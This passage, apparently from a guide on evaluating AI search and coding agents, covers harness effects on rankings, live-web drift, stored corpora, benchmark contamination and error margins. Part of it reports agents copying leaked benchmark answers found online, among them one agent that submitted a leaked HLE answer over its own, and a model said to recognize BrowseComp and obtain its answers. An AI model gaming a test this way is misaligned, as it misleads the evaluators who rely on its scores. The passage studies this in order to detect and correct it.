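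Shi and colleagues have much stronger evidence, since they ran a planned experiment across many benchmarks, while Zhang and colleagues rely heavily on published examples. In several of those examples, someone had set out to improve a harness and succeeded, which makes harnesses look more powerful than they would in a random sample. But the eight models in Shi and colleagues' experiment range from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5 nano, which almost guarantees a large gap between models. Their estimate of the harness effect is also an average over benchmarks and models, so a gain for one can cancel a loss for another.

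Both findings can therefore be true. Replacing a weak model with a strong one usually raises the score more than replacing one competent harness with another. But developers advertise comparisons between the best models, and in those the harness can easily determine which model scores higher.

Hardy and colleagues measured how well models keep their ranking when the harness changes, using a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement. Their estimates range from 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on real websites, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are rough (the one for Online Mind2Web could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to 0.58) because most of these benchmarks had only two or three harnesses.

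Adding more questions does little to solve this problem. If a test had infinitely many questions, the reliability of its ranking of models would still be no higher than

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(interaction) / number of harnesses),

where each σ² is a variance. The number of questions has dropped out of the formula. For Online Mind2Web, unlimited questions would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing in more harnesses shrinks the interaction term, so a tester with money for either 500 more questions or a second harness will often learn more about the models from the second harness.

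### A common harness or a tailored one?

ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface. The interface provides all the information a model needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve them with it. A shared harness also stops a developer from outscoring others by building better software around its model.

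OpenAI objects that a harness that discards reasoning after every move tests its models in a way that nobody using ChatGPT or Codex would encounter. It trains the models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. In OpenAI's view, the tester is therefore handicapping the models, and the same harness can affect one model more than another if that model relies more on its private reasoning. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use its product settings. Following that recommendation would benefit OpenAI, though this doesn't invalidate its argument.

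The HAL team had started from the common-harness side and ended up doubting it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's post from December 2025, explains that it had expected models and harnesses to be only loosely connected, so that one harness could serve for comparing all models. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the harness HAL had been using. The team checked and agreed:

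| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Of the four models, the one that scores highest in CORE-Agent scores lowest in Claude Code. This is the benchmark where Hardy and colleagues found the order of models most stable, so a high coefficient across a long list of strong and weak models does not guarantee that a few similar models will keep their order.

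After correcting grading errors by hand, the HAL team raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95% and declared the benchmark solved. The comparison with its 42% in CORE-Agent should still use the uncorrected 78%, because the team found the errors by checking the stronger agent's answers. The team was unsure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, companies that make both the model and the harness have an advantage that no outside harness can match.

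But a developer's own harness doesn't always help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better than METR's own harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's harnesses simply has the agent act, see the result and repeat. Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard but gave it no advantage on METR's tasks, so a tester can't assume that the developer's harness is stronger without trying it.

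A common harness helps someone choose a model for an agent with a similar interface. A tailored harness shows what a model can do with good support, which matters more to a customer buying the finished product or to someone worried about what a model might be able to do. Neither shows that one model is better than another in general, because that would require the model to keep its lead when the harness changes.

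Zhang and colleagues propose testing this by running each model in each harness and counting how often the order of two models reverses. A full grid can be expensive: Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computation for 16 combinations of model and harness across all their benchmarks. But checking a claim about two models on one benchmark takes only four combinations, with each model run in two harnesses. If the same model scores higher in both, the claim is much stronger.

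ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses and labels them separately, so readers are less likely to mistakenly compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the Standard harness.

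## Can a test on the live web be repeated?

An agent that searches the live web can score differently a month later, even if its model, harness and computer stay the same, because the web is part of the test and the tester doesn't control it.

Suppose someone reruns the question about the Velden branch three months after the first run. By then:

- The archive may have reorganized its website, so that the annual report's old address leads to an error page.
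- The search engine may rank the report lower. In *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of research questions about images, each text search returns only the top three results, so a page that slips from third place to fourth is effectively gone.
- The archive may now ask visitors to prove that they are human, which can stop an agent. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web agents, predicts that such measures will become more restrictive.
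- The search service may return shorter snippets that no longer include the name Ostrum.
- A railway enthusiast may have published a page with both the station and the passenger figure, which makes the question easier.

Two runs on the same day can differ too. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists the agent's location, the time of the run and temporary changes on a website's servers among the factors that make results hard to compare.

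Testers usually can't find out what changed in the search results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) sends its agents' searches through Tavily, a commercial service that doesn't disclose its index, how it ranks results or how it keeps them fresh. The paper advises readers to treat a score as an average over Tavily's possible states, and to look for the cause of an individual failure before blaming the model.

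### Answers that expire

A correct answer can also become wrong before anyone checks it. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens on 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. The grader compares each claim with the cited page as it stands on the day of grading, so a good recommendation is marked wrong if the shop has since raised the price to $80.

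The team saved a set of agents' outputs for all 77 tasks and graded them three times. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. An inconsistent grader can't explain a drop of that size, because another run, graded five times in quick succession, scored between 85.5% and 86.3% each time.

Huang and colleagues also ran three agents on two occasions 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. The scores did not systematically decline, and the agents stayed in the same order. So the old answers had gone out of date, but the tasks had not become harder. Grading one agent's month-old answers alongside another's new ones could unfairly lower the first agent's score by several points.

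A benchmark with a fixed answer key has the reverse problem, since the agent may find the current figure while the key still has the old one. Question writers try to avoid this by choosing facts that shouldn't change, but that isn't always enough. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of 300 Korean questions in the style of BrowseComp, warns that its questions will need repeated checks to make sure each still has one answer an agent can reach.

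### Saved searches and date filters

The easiest remedy is to save what the search engine returned. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark whose grader searches the web, stores every response together with the query, the settings and the date limit. If the grader makes the same search again, it gets the saved response, and only a new query goes to the live web.

Replaying saved pages works for a grader that repeats its own queries. It works much less well for agents, because a second agent will word its searches differently, and even the same agent may do so on a second run. Saved pages are still useful for auditing. *LongSearchEval* (2026) points out that a cited page may later change, redirect, disappear or block visitors, while a saved excerpt preserves what the tester saw.

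Another remedy is to ask the search engine only for pages published before a certain date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, describes a test of this in which a model used search results to forecast 150 prediction-market questions that had already been settled. With only a publication-date filter, the model's forecasts beat the market's prices at the time by 0.052 on the Brier score (a measure of forecasting error). Later information probably got through the filter, for instance on pages that had been updated. When the model used a service that returns dated copies of pages, it did only as well as the market.

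Even the dated copies did not recreate the search engine of the time. The service slightly favored papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff date, about as much as live search does.

### FutureSearch's stored web

A more thorough solution is a fixed corpus, a stored set of documents that replaces the live web for every agent. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) built one at FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to do research for clients. Their benchmark, *Deep Research Bench* (not the similarly named *DeepResearch Bench*), covers 89 research tasks, including finding a reliable figure, tracing a claim to its original source and compiling a dataset. For each task, an automated procedure ran many searches on the topic and stored the pages it found, typically 10,000 to 111,000 depending on the type of task.

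When an agent searches this stored web, the software does the following:

1. It sends the query to a live Google search service.
2. It removes every result for which it has no stored copy, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to fill some of the gaps.
3. It has a small model write new snippets from the stored text.
4. It returns the list in Google's usual format.

The pages are therefore frozen, but their order still comes from Google on the day of the test. As newer pages enter Google's results, fewer results will have a stored copy, so an agent tested years later could get shorter lists of results than one tested in 2025. The team assumed the live ordering has little effect and left the question for later work.

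Bosse and colleagues ran eleven models on both the live and the stored web, twice per task. Nine of the eleven did worse on the stored web, and the average loss was about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. o3 had the best live score, 0.51, and scored 0.46 on stored pages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning fell from 0.48 to 0.39, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.45 to 0.46.

The models ranked in a similar order on the live and stored webs, though five of the 55 pairs reversed and one became a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth on the live web and tied for first on the stored one. This is good evidence that the stored web separates strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can rank the top four. With 89 tasks and two attempts at each, some of the reversals may be due to chance.

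### BrowseComp-Plus and the choice of retriever

A corpus containing only the checked evidence for BrowseComp-Plus's 830 questions would make the search trivial, so Chen and colleagues also needed pages that would mislead a careless agent. To find them, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected up to 100 Google results for each of those.

For the question about the closed station, these might be searches for stations that closed in the 1960s and for villages with paper mills. The pages they return match part of the question but don't answer it. The average question has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 misleading ones, and the agent searches all 100,195 documents in the corpus at once.

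Because the documents stay the same, a tester can change just the retriever, the program that picks documents in response to a query. BM25, a method from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to turn texts into lists of numbers, and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. It can therefore find a relevant page that uses different words. The 2026 edition of the paper gives these results:

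| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

GPT-5's figures are the same as in the 2025 edition. It gained 14 points while making slightly fewer searches per question and costing about 10% less. The better retriever more than doubled the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, and moved both ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. So to make scores comparable, the tester has to fix the retriever as well as the corpus, or report results with several retrievers.

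With live Google search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%. The stored corpus was therefore harder than the live web with one retriever and easier with the other.

Chen and colleagues also checked that the corpus contains the evidence an agent needs. When they gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. Human reviewers confirmed that the evidence was sufficient for the rest.

### Three other ways to build a corpus

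*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) uses two general collections of web pages that others assembled for other purposes. One has about 87 million English pages from 2022, and the other has more than 180 million pages from late 2024. The questions come from Bing's search logs. The system also serves the stored copy of any page that a report cites, so a grader can check the citation after the original is gone.

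*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 100 tasks its own small corpus. Each corpus mixes pages that support the answer, pages that are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and pages that are irrelevant. The tester can choose a total length from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the longest version averages 466 pages.

*DRBench Pro* uses a copy of English Wikipedia from July 1, 2026. Seven models searched this copy with the same tools, workflow and budget. Nine other entries, including OpenAI's o3 deep-research agent and Claude Opus 5, used their own search on the live web.

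All five projects have results for at least one system on both stored and live pages:

| Benchmark | System | Stored pages | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research Bench* | o3 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 55.9% or 70.1% | 59.9% |
| *DeepResearchGym* | GPT-Researcher | 64.7 | 60.6 |
| *DR³-Eval* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Qwen3.8 Max | 47.9% | 36.5% |

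(The *DeepResearchGym* figures are for how many of the expected key points the report covered.)

The closest match is in *DR³-Eval*, where the other model tested, Qwen3-235B, scored 48.3 on stored pages and 48.0 on the live web. These averages are close because changes in the individual measures offset each other. On the live web, Qwen cited fewer of the required sources (28.0% instead of 36.3%) but followed instructions better (79.2% instead of 73.6%). Xie and colleagues describe the citation results as particularly consistent, which is true for Gemini but not for Qwen.

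*DeepResearchGym* also found that the five systems run in both settings kept roughly the same order, but their scores on individual questions often differed between settings, especially for citations. A stored corpus can therefore be a fair substitute for the live web when ranking systems, but a poor guide to how an agent will handle a particular question.

### Does a corpus built around the answers make the search easier?

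Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus by working backwards from known answers, which guarantees that it contains the evidence. The live web may not. But this method also removes some of the difficulties of a real search. They dropped 137 questions because they could not download at least one of the necessary pages, and another 42 because the questions required distances from Google Maps. The remaining questions have sources that are easy to collect. Because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the corpus may also favor sources that o3 finds easily.

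*UniACE* (2026), another framework for testing agents, restored many of the questions that BrowseComp-Plus had dropped. It used agents running on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to search the web for new sources, then stored the pages they found. This makes the benchmark more complete but could give those two models an advantage over others.

The clearest evidence that stored pages can inflate an agent's scores comes from *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested one small model on six benchmarks, first with stored search results and then with a live search service. The live scores were lower on five benchmarks, by up to 8 points, and the same on the sixth. The paper attributes the larger drops to live search returning less targeted results than the stored documents, which were highly relevant. It still calls the two sets of scores strongly consistent, because the model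 did well on the same benchmarks in both. Since only one model was tested, this does not show that two models would rank in the same order with stored and live results.

Misleading pages are harder to store than helpful ones. Bosse and colleagues note that a designer can easily predict the path to the right answer and include its pages, but can't predict the many paths to wrong answers. If the local history site with the wrong closing date for Ostrum isn't in the corpus, it can't mislead any agent. In a 20-task experiment with *DR³-Eval*, removing the misleading pages improved every model's results considerably.

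The size of the corpus also matters, though perhaps more for scores than for rankings. When the *DR³-Eval* corpus grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 70.7 to 65.6 and GLM-4.7's fell from 69.8 to 64.1, but all eight models ranked in the same order at 64,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues expanded the corpus much further, from 100,195 documents to almost 9.8 million. With the better retriever, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They concluded that the original size was sufficient, because the larger corpus did not change which retrievers and agents did better. But they ran this test only on two weak models that averaged fewer than two searches per question. The larger corpus's effect on the score of GPT-5, which made twenty or more searches per question, is unknown.

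A corpus can also make a task harder than it should be. On the live web, an agent might have found a good source that the designers never thought of. If the corpus lacks that page, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. This may partly explain why most models did worse on FutureSearch's stored web.

One way around these problems is to move existing questions onto a corpus that nobody built for the test. *CMASS* (2026) does this with ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. Every condition in a question must have support somewhere in the collection, so questions that need a page it lacks have to be dropped. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) also argues that searching millions of pages is more realistic than searching a small curated set, and moves BrowseComp-style questions onto Wikipedia. *CORE* (2026), which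 uses these questions, reports that there are 232 of them and that its own copy of Wikipedia has about 6 million articles.

An independent corpus can still match the grading criteria too closely. *DRBench Pro* takes both its corpus and its criteria for grading reports from Wikipedia, so an agent that can search only Wikipedia is more likely to find the facts needed for a good grade than one searching the whole web. This could explain some of Qwen3.8 Max's 11-point advantage on stored pages, although the workflow around the model was also different. *DeepResearchGym* has a milder version of the problem because its key points come from pages that Bing users clicked on, which belong to the same 2022 collection that the agents search.

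### Products that bring their own search

Many of the agents that people buy can't be tested on a stored web. FutureSearch could not connect commercial products such as OpenAI's deep research to its stored web, so it ran eleven of them on the live web, once per task. It used only 66 of the 89 tasks because the others depend on blocking pages that contain the answer. Ning and colleagues likewise have no stored-web scores for Perplexity's deep-research agent or OpenAI's search model.

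Listing both kinds of result together can mislead readers. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% with the Wikipedia copy, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8% with its own live search. These scores make the models look equal, but when both used their own live search, Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points lower. The paper keeps the two kinds of result separate, and readers should too.

### When a live test is the better choice

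A fixed corpus is better for testing whether a new model searches better than last year's, or whether a change to a harness helped, because anyone can repeat the test later with the same pages and retriever. But someone choosing between two finished products this month should test them on the live web, because each product's search system is part of what the customer pays for. Tasks that depend on current prices, opening hours or news also need the live web, since a corpus from 2022 or 2024 can't cover them.

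For such a comparison, *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends running all the agents within a short, continuous period and saving the raw search responses. It is better still to give both agents the Velden question within minutes of each other, then give both the next one. *OWE-Bench* reports running some of its control tests two days after the runs they were meant to match, instead of mixing the two. The tester should also run both agents from the same location and grade the answers immediately.

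The agents still won't see identical pages, because they search for different things and a website may block one company's software but not another's. That is acceptable when comparing products, but a fixed corpus is better for comparing the underlying models.

A live score also can't serve as a lasting record to beat. Suppose agent A scored 62% in March and agent B scores 66% in September. If the tester reruns A in September and it gets 58%, B leads by 8 points rather than 4. The 4-point gap mixes the difference between the agents with six months of changes to the web. If A's developer also changed the product after March, which may have happened, nobody can tell how much of A's decline came from the web, but the September comparison is still fair to both products as they were that month.

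## What if the agent finds or already knows the answers?

Suppose someone uploads the benchmark containing the Velden question and its answers to a public website. An agent that searches for the question's wording may find the page, copy "Ostrum, 4,112" and get full credit without opening the annual report. Finding the test question or its answer online during the test is called search-time contamination.

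A model may also have learned the answer in training, either from the uploaded page or from the annual report that contains the passenger figure. Only the uploaded page is a leak of the benchmark, but in either case the agent can score well on a search test with very little searching. Evaluators may be able to tell from a trace that an agent opened a page with the answer, but not what the model learned in training.

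### Answers on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents for Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They used three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; GPQA, with graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, with short factual questions. All three were meant for models without web access, but developers were also using them to advertise search agents.

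The team saved the address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name. This check flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each agent, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. Third parties had uploaded the benchmark copies that the team examined, with the answers included.

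The matching rule was crude. It missed all other websites, and for HLE it searched for the letters "hle", which could also match words like "athlete". But some traces leave little doubt that the agent copied answers. In one, it worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and submitted that instead.

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the others. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun is much better evidence because it compares the agents on the same questions. On GPQA, the flagged questions had not looked easier for the agents than the rest, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them.

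The effect on the whole benchmark is small. If the 15% is in percentage points, the effect adds about half a point to an HLE score (3.4% × 15), though other sites may add more. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when the team allowed only pages from before each benchmark's release, but this also removed newer pages that were legitimately useful.

### Three grades of leakage

A Hugging Face address is only a hint that an agent saw an answer, since the page may contain the questions alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three grades of leakage and detect each one differently:

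| Grade | Velden example | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | The search results include a link to the benchmark's dataset | Match the address against a list of sites and keywords |
| Question context | The agent opens a forum post that asks the same question but has no reply | Measure the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer | The agent opens a page with both the question and "Ostrum, 4,112" | A judge model compares the page with the question and answer |

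People confirmed about 95% of the judge model's reports of leaked answers on one benchmark and all of them on another, where the model also found 83% of the leaks that people had identified. The address list is much looser, since it includes all of the code-sharing site GitHub and any address containing "test" or "question".

The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba that provides full traces, on six sets of medical or biomedical questions. The share of questions with a leaked answer varied widely:

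| Benchmark | Released | Questions | With a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites republish them. General research questions probably leak less often than these.

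Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. That figure comes from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions but 20.8% on the 77 with no leakage at all. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the gap could be due to chance or difficulty. Answers leaked for only three questions. The agent got all three right, but if it had missed them all without the leaks, its score would have been only two points lower.

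The same calculation gives an implausible result for MedMCQA, which has by far the most leaked answers. The agent scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the questions without leakage, which would imply that leaks lowered its score. Perhaps the agent searched longer on hard questions and so came across more benchmark pages.

A better estimate uses the 507 MedMCQA questions with leaked answers, of which the agent got about 95% right. On questions where it saw a suspicious address but nothing worse, it got 84% right. If it had also scored 84% on the 507, its overall score would have been about 2.5 points lower. This estimate is still rough, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

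Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without the leaks.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks either. An agent from Valyu, which searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from articles in that database, it had a leak on most questions (the paper gives both 65% and 78%).

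### How a small leak can change a ranking

The inflation of an agent's score is

inflation = (share of questions with leaked answers) × (rise in accuracy on those questions).

If two agents benefit equally from leaked answers, their ranking stays the same, but different search tools find different pages. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Leaks on that site would therefore have helped Perplexity's agents but hardly any of the others.

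The best agents often score so close together that finding or already knowing a few answers could change their ranking. In R&D World's June comparison (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp and Claude Opus 4.8, working as a single agent, scored 84.3%, a gap of about one question out of 1,266.

Corrections for leaked answers can be larger than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, records two revisions to its BrowseComp scores after the company improved its trace checks:

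- For the single agent, the new check flagged three more answers. Anthropic counted them as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.
- For a version in which one agent delegates to several others, it flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Each revision changed the score by about 0.24 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had counted all 11 flagged answers as wrong instead of rerunning the questions, the second score would have fallen to about 85.9%. Rerunning is fairer, because an agent that comes across a leaked answer may not have needed it.

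A model can also recognize a benchmark and obtain its answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026).

### Answers the model already knows

Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of their training data, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. Anthropic says that this "is not an exact science" and suspects that contamination inflated Opus 4.6's score of 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Looking for exact copies isn't enough, because *LeakScale* (2026), a study of how exposure to a benchmark affects scores, found that the effects extend beyond the exact wording. Developers also wouldn't want to remove all the underlying facts, because a model should learn subjects like railway history even if that makes the Velden question easier.

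*LiveBrowseComp* measured how many BrowseComp questions six models could answer from memory. The models had no tools, were told to guess if they were unsure, and got four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score, 20.4%. These are pass@4 scores, so scores for a single attempt would be lower, but 44.5% is still high for a benchmark that most people fail even with a browser.

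With search tools, the MiniMax and DeepSeek models score almost the same on BrowseComp, at 60.4% and 61.4%. On *LiveBrowseComp*'s 335 questions about recent facts, MiniMax scored 28.0% and DeepSeek 38.3%. Someone choosing an agent to research current events would want to know about that 10-point difference, which BrowseComp scores don't show.

The paper also tested agents that could search but couldn't find the evidence. It removed every supporting document from the *BrowseComp-Plus* corpus and left the misleading and irrelevant ones. The agents' average pass@4 score was 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

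The paper's explanation is that agents mostly use search to confirm their guesses and do badly when they can't. That may be right, but the instructions differed too. Without tools, the models had to make their best guess, while the standard search instructions told most of them to "avoid unsupported speculation". Some of the lost answers may be correct guesses that the agents sensibly declined to give. The misleading pages probably also led them to wrong answers.

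### Memory or harder questions?

The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* start from dated records of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. The designers removed widely reported events, which models can learn about quickly. Reviewers then searched for older pages and dropped any question where these could replace all the recent evidence. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

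With search, the paper's abstract gives a drop of 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp. The scores for the 11 models actually give drops of 14 to 36 points, with an average of 29. These are the six for which the paper also reports scores without search on BrowseComp-Plus, the checked subset of BrowseComp:

| Model | Without search (pass@4) | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
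| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

(The scores with search are averages over four attempts.)

The paper attributes the drop to memory because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. Using only web search, they solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on both. This is good evidence that the new questions aren't simply harder for everyone.

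But remembered answers alone don't explain the table. MiniMax could answer about twice as many questions from memory as most of the others, yet its drop was about the same size as theirs. Kimi K2.5 lost 30 points, although it could answer only about 20% of the questions without search, even with four attempts. At least 10 points of its drop must have had another cause.

Partial knowledge could explain some of this. A model that can't name Ostrum may still know which railway companies went bankrupt, and this helps it choose better searches. Questions about last month's events remove that advantage too.

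The new questions may also be harder for agents in particular. Recent, obscure facts appear on few pages, which search engines may not have indexed well. All the agents used the same search service, and the paper acknowledges that another one might give different results. Memory, including partial knowledge, probably explains a large part of the drop, but the 29-point average is better treated as an upper limit on memory's effect.

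To tell whether an agent scores well because it remembers the answers or because the tasks are easy, evaluators can pair each benchmark task with a similar task from outside the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) did this for coding agents that have to find the relevant file from a description of a problem. The description already contained the path or name of a correct file in 31.7% of the 199 benchmark tasks and 28.6% of the matched tasks, so the problem was not specific to the benchmark. The audit excluded the affected pairs before comparing scores, which left only about half of the pairs. A search benchmark could similarly pair recent facts with older ones that appear on equally few pages.

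The changes in ranking are suggestive but not conclusive. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last of 11 models on BrowseComp to sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*, and GPT-5.4 replaced Seed 2.0 at the top. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

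### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Prevents or detects found answers? | Deals with memory? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | Yes, until someone leaks them | Only memorized benchmark answers | Outsiders can't check the answer key |
| Blocklists | Only on sites the tester knows about | No | They also block useful pages |
| Trace checks | Yes, if the trace is complete | No | They can miss leaks |
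| Fresh questions | Yes, for a while | Yes, mostly | They need constant replacement |

Withheld answers are hard to keep secret once anyone outside has them. HLE and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but the copies that Perplexity's agents found were unrestricted. Benchmark designers also include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Han and colleagues found that some people had cut the string out before uploading their copies. Even if the answers stayed secret, a model could still know the underlying facts.

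For HLE, Anthropic uses a published blocklist of 27 patterns and blocks any web address that contains one of them. The patterns cover all of Hugging Face, several homework-help sites, and individual papers and posts that discuss the questions. Blocking an entire site can also remove legitimate sources, so a fair comparison between two agents should use the same blocklist for both. Rivals can do this because the list is public.

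Trace checks can catch what a blocklist misses. Anthropic has a model review every HLE trace, and people then examine the suspicious ones. The first version of this check missed three cases, and correcting them lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. *OWE-Bench* reviewed all 2,912 attempts on its leaderboard and gave a zero to eight that broke the rules, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. These corrections were small, but nobody could have known that without checking. Outsiders often can't check commercial research agents this way, because the agents may show only the pages they visited, not their full traces.

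Of the four, only **fresh questions** deal with both problems, but they don't stay fresh. *LeakScale* points out that exposure begins as soon as a benchmark becomes public. A fixed corpus without the leaked pages would stop agents from finding the answers, but later models could still learn them.

Writing replacement questions by hand takes a lot of work. *EvoBrowseComp* automates it, so its designers can regenerate the benchmark's 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, as the questions age. Models seem able to answer more of these automated questions from memory, since some scored up to about 11% without search, compared with less than 2% on *LiveBrowseComp*. Each new edition also makes old scores obsolete, so a tester has to run every agent again.

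A developer that can't write new questions can at least run its model without search and publish the result. On BrowseComp, search added 28.5 points to MiniMax's pass@4 score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's. These gains exaggerate the difference between the two, because MiniMax answered more questions without search and so had fewer left to solve. If each model still solved every question it could answer without search, then search let MiniMax solve about 51% of its remaining questions and DeepSeek about 62%. That difference is still large for two agents whose ordinary BrowseComp scores are one point apart.

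## How many runs does a comparison need?

The top two entries on Princeton University's GAIA leaderboard scored 64.85% and 64.24%, or 107 and 106 correct answers out of 165. The models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both at high effort and in the same harness. Each score comes from a single run, so the leaderboard has no error bars for either.

Luck could have produced this one-question lead in two ways. A different set of 165 questions might have suited the other model better. Or the agents might have scored differently on the same questions in another run, since an agent that words one search differently may never open the annual report with Ostrum's passenger figure. Running the agents again averages out the variation between runs, but not the luck in which questions were chosen.

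### The margin around one run

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score an agent would get with unlimited questions of the same kind. For an agent that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right in one run, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For Claude Opus 4, the standard error is √(0.6485 × 0.3515 / 165), or 3.7 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.3 points on either side. The score is therefore compatible with a true value from 58% to 72%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's range is almost identical. This margin already covers luck in both the choice of questions and the run itself, because a single run on randomly chosen questions involves both.

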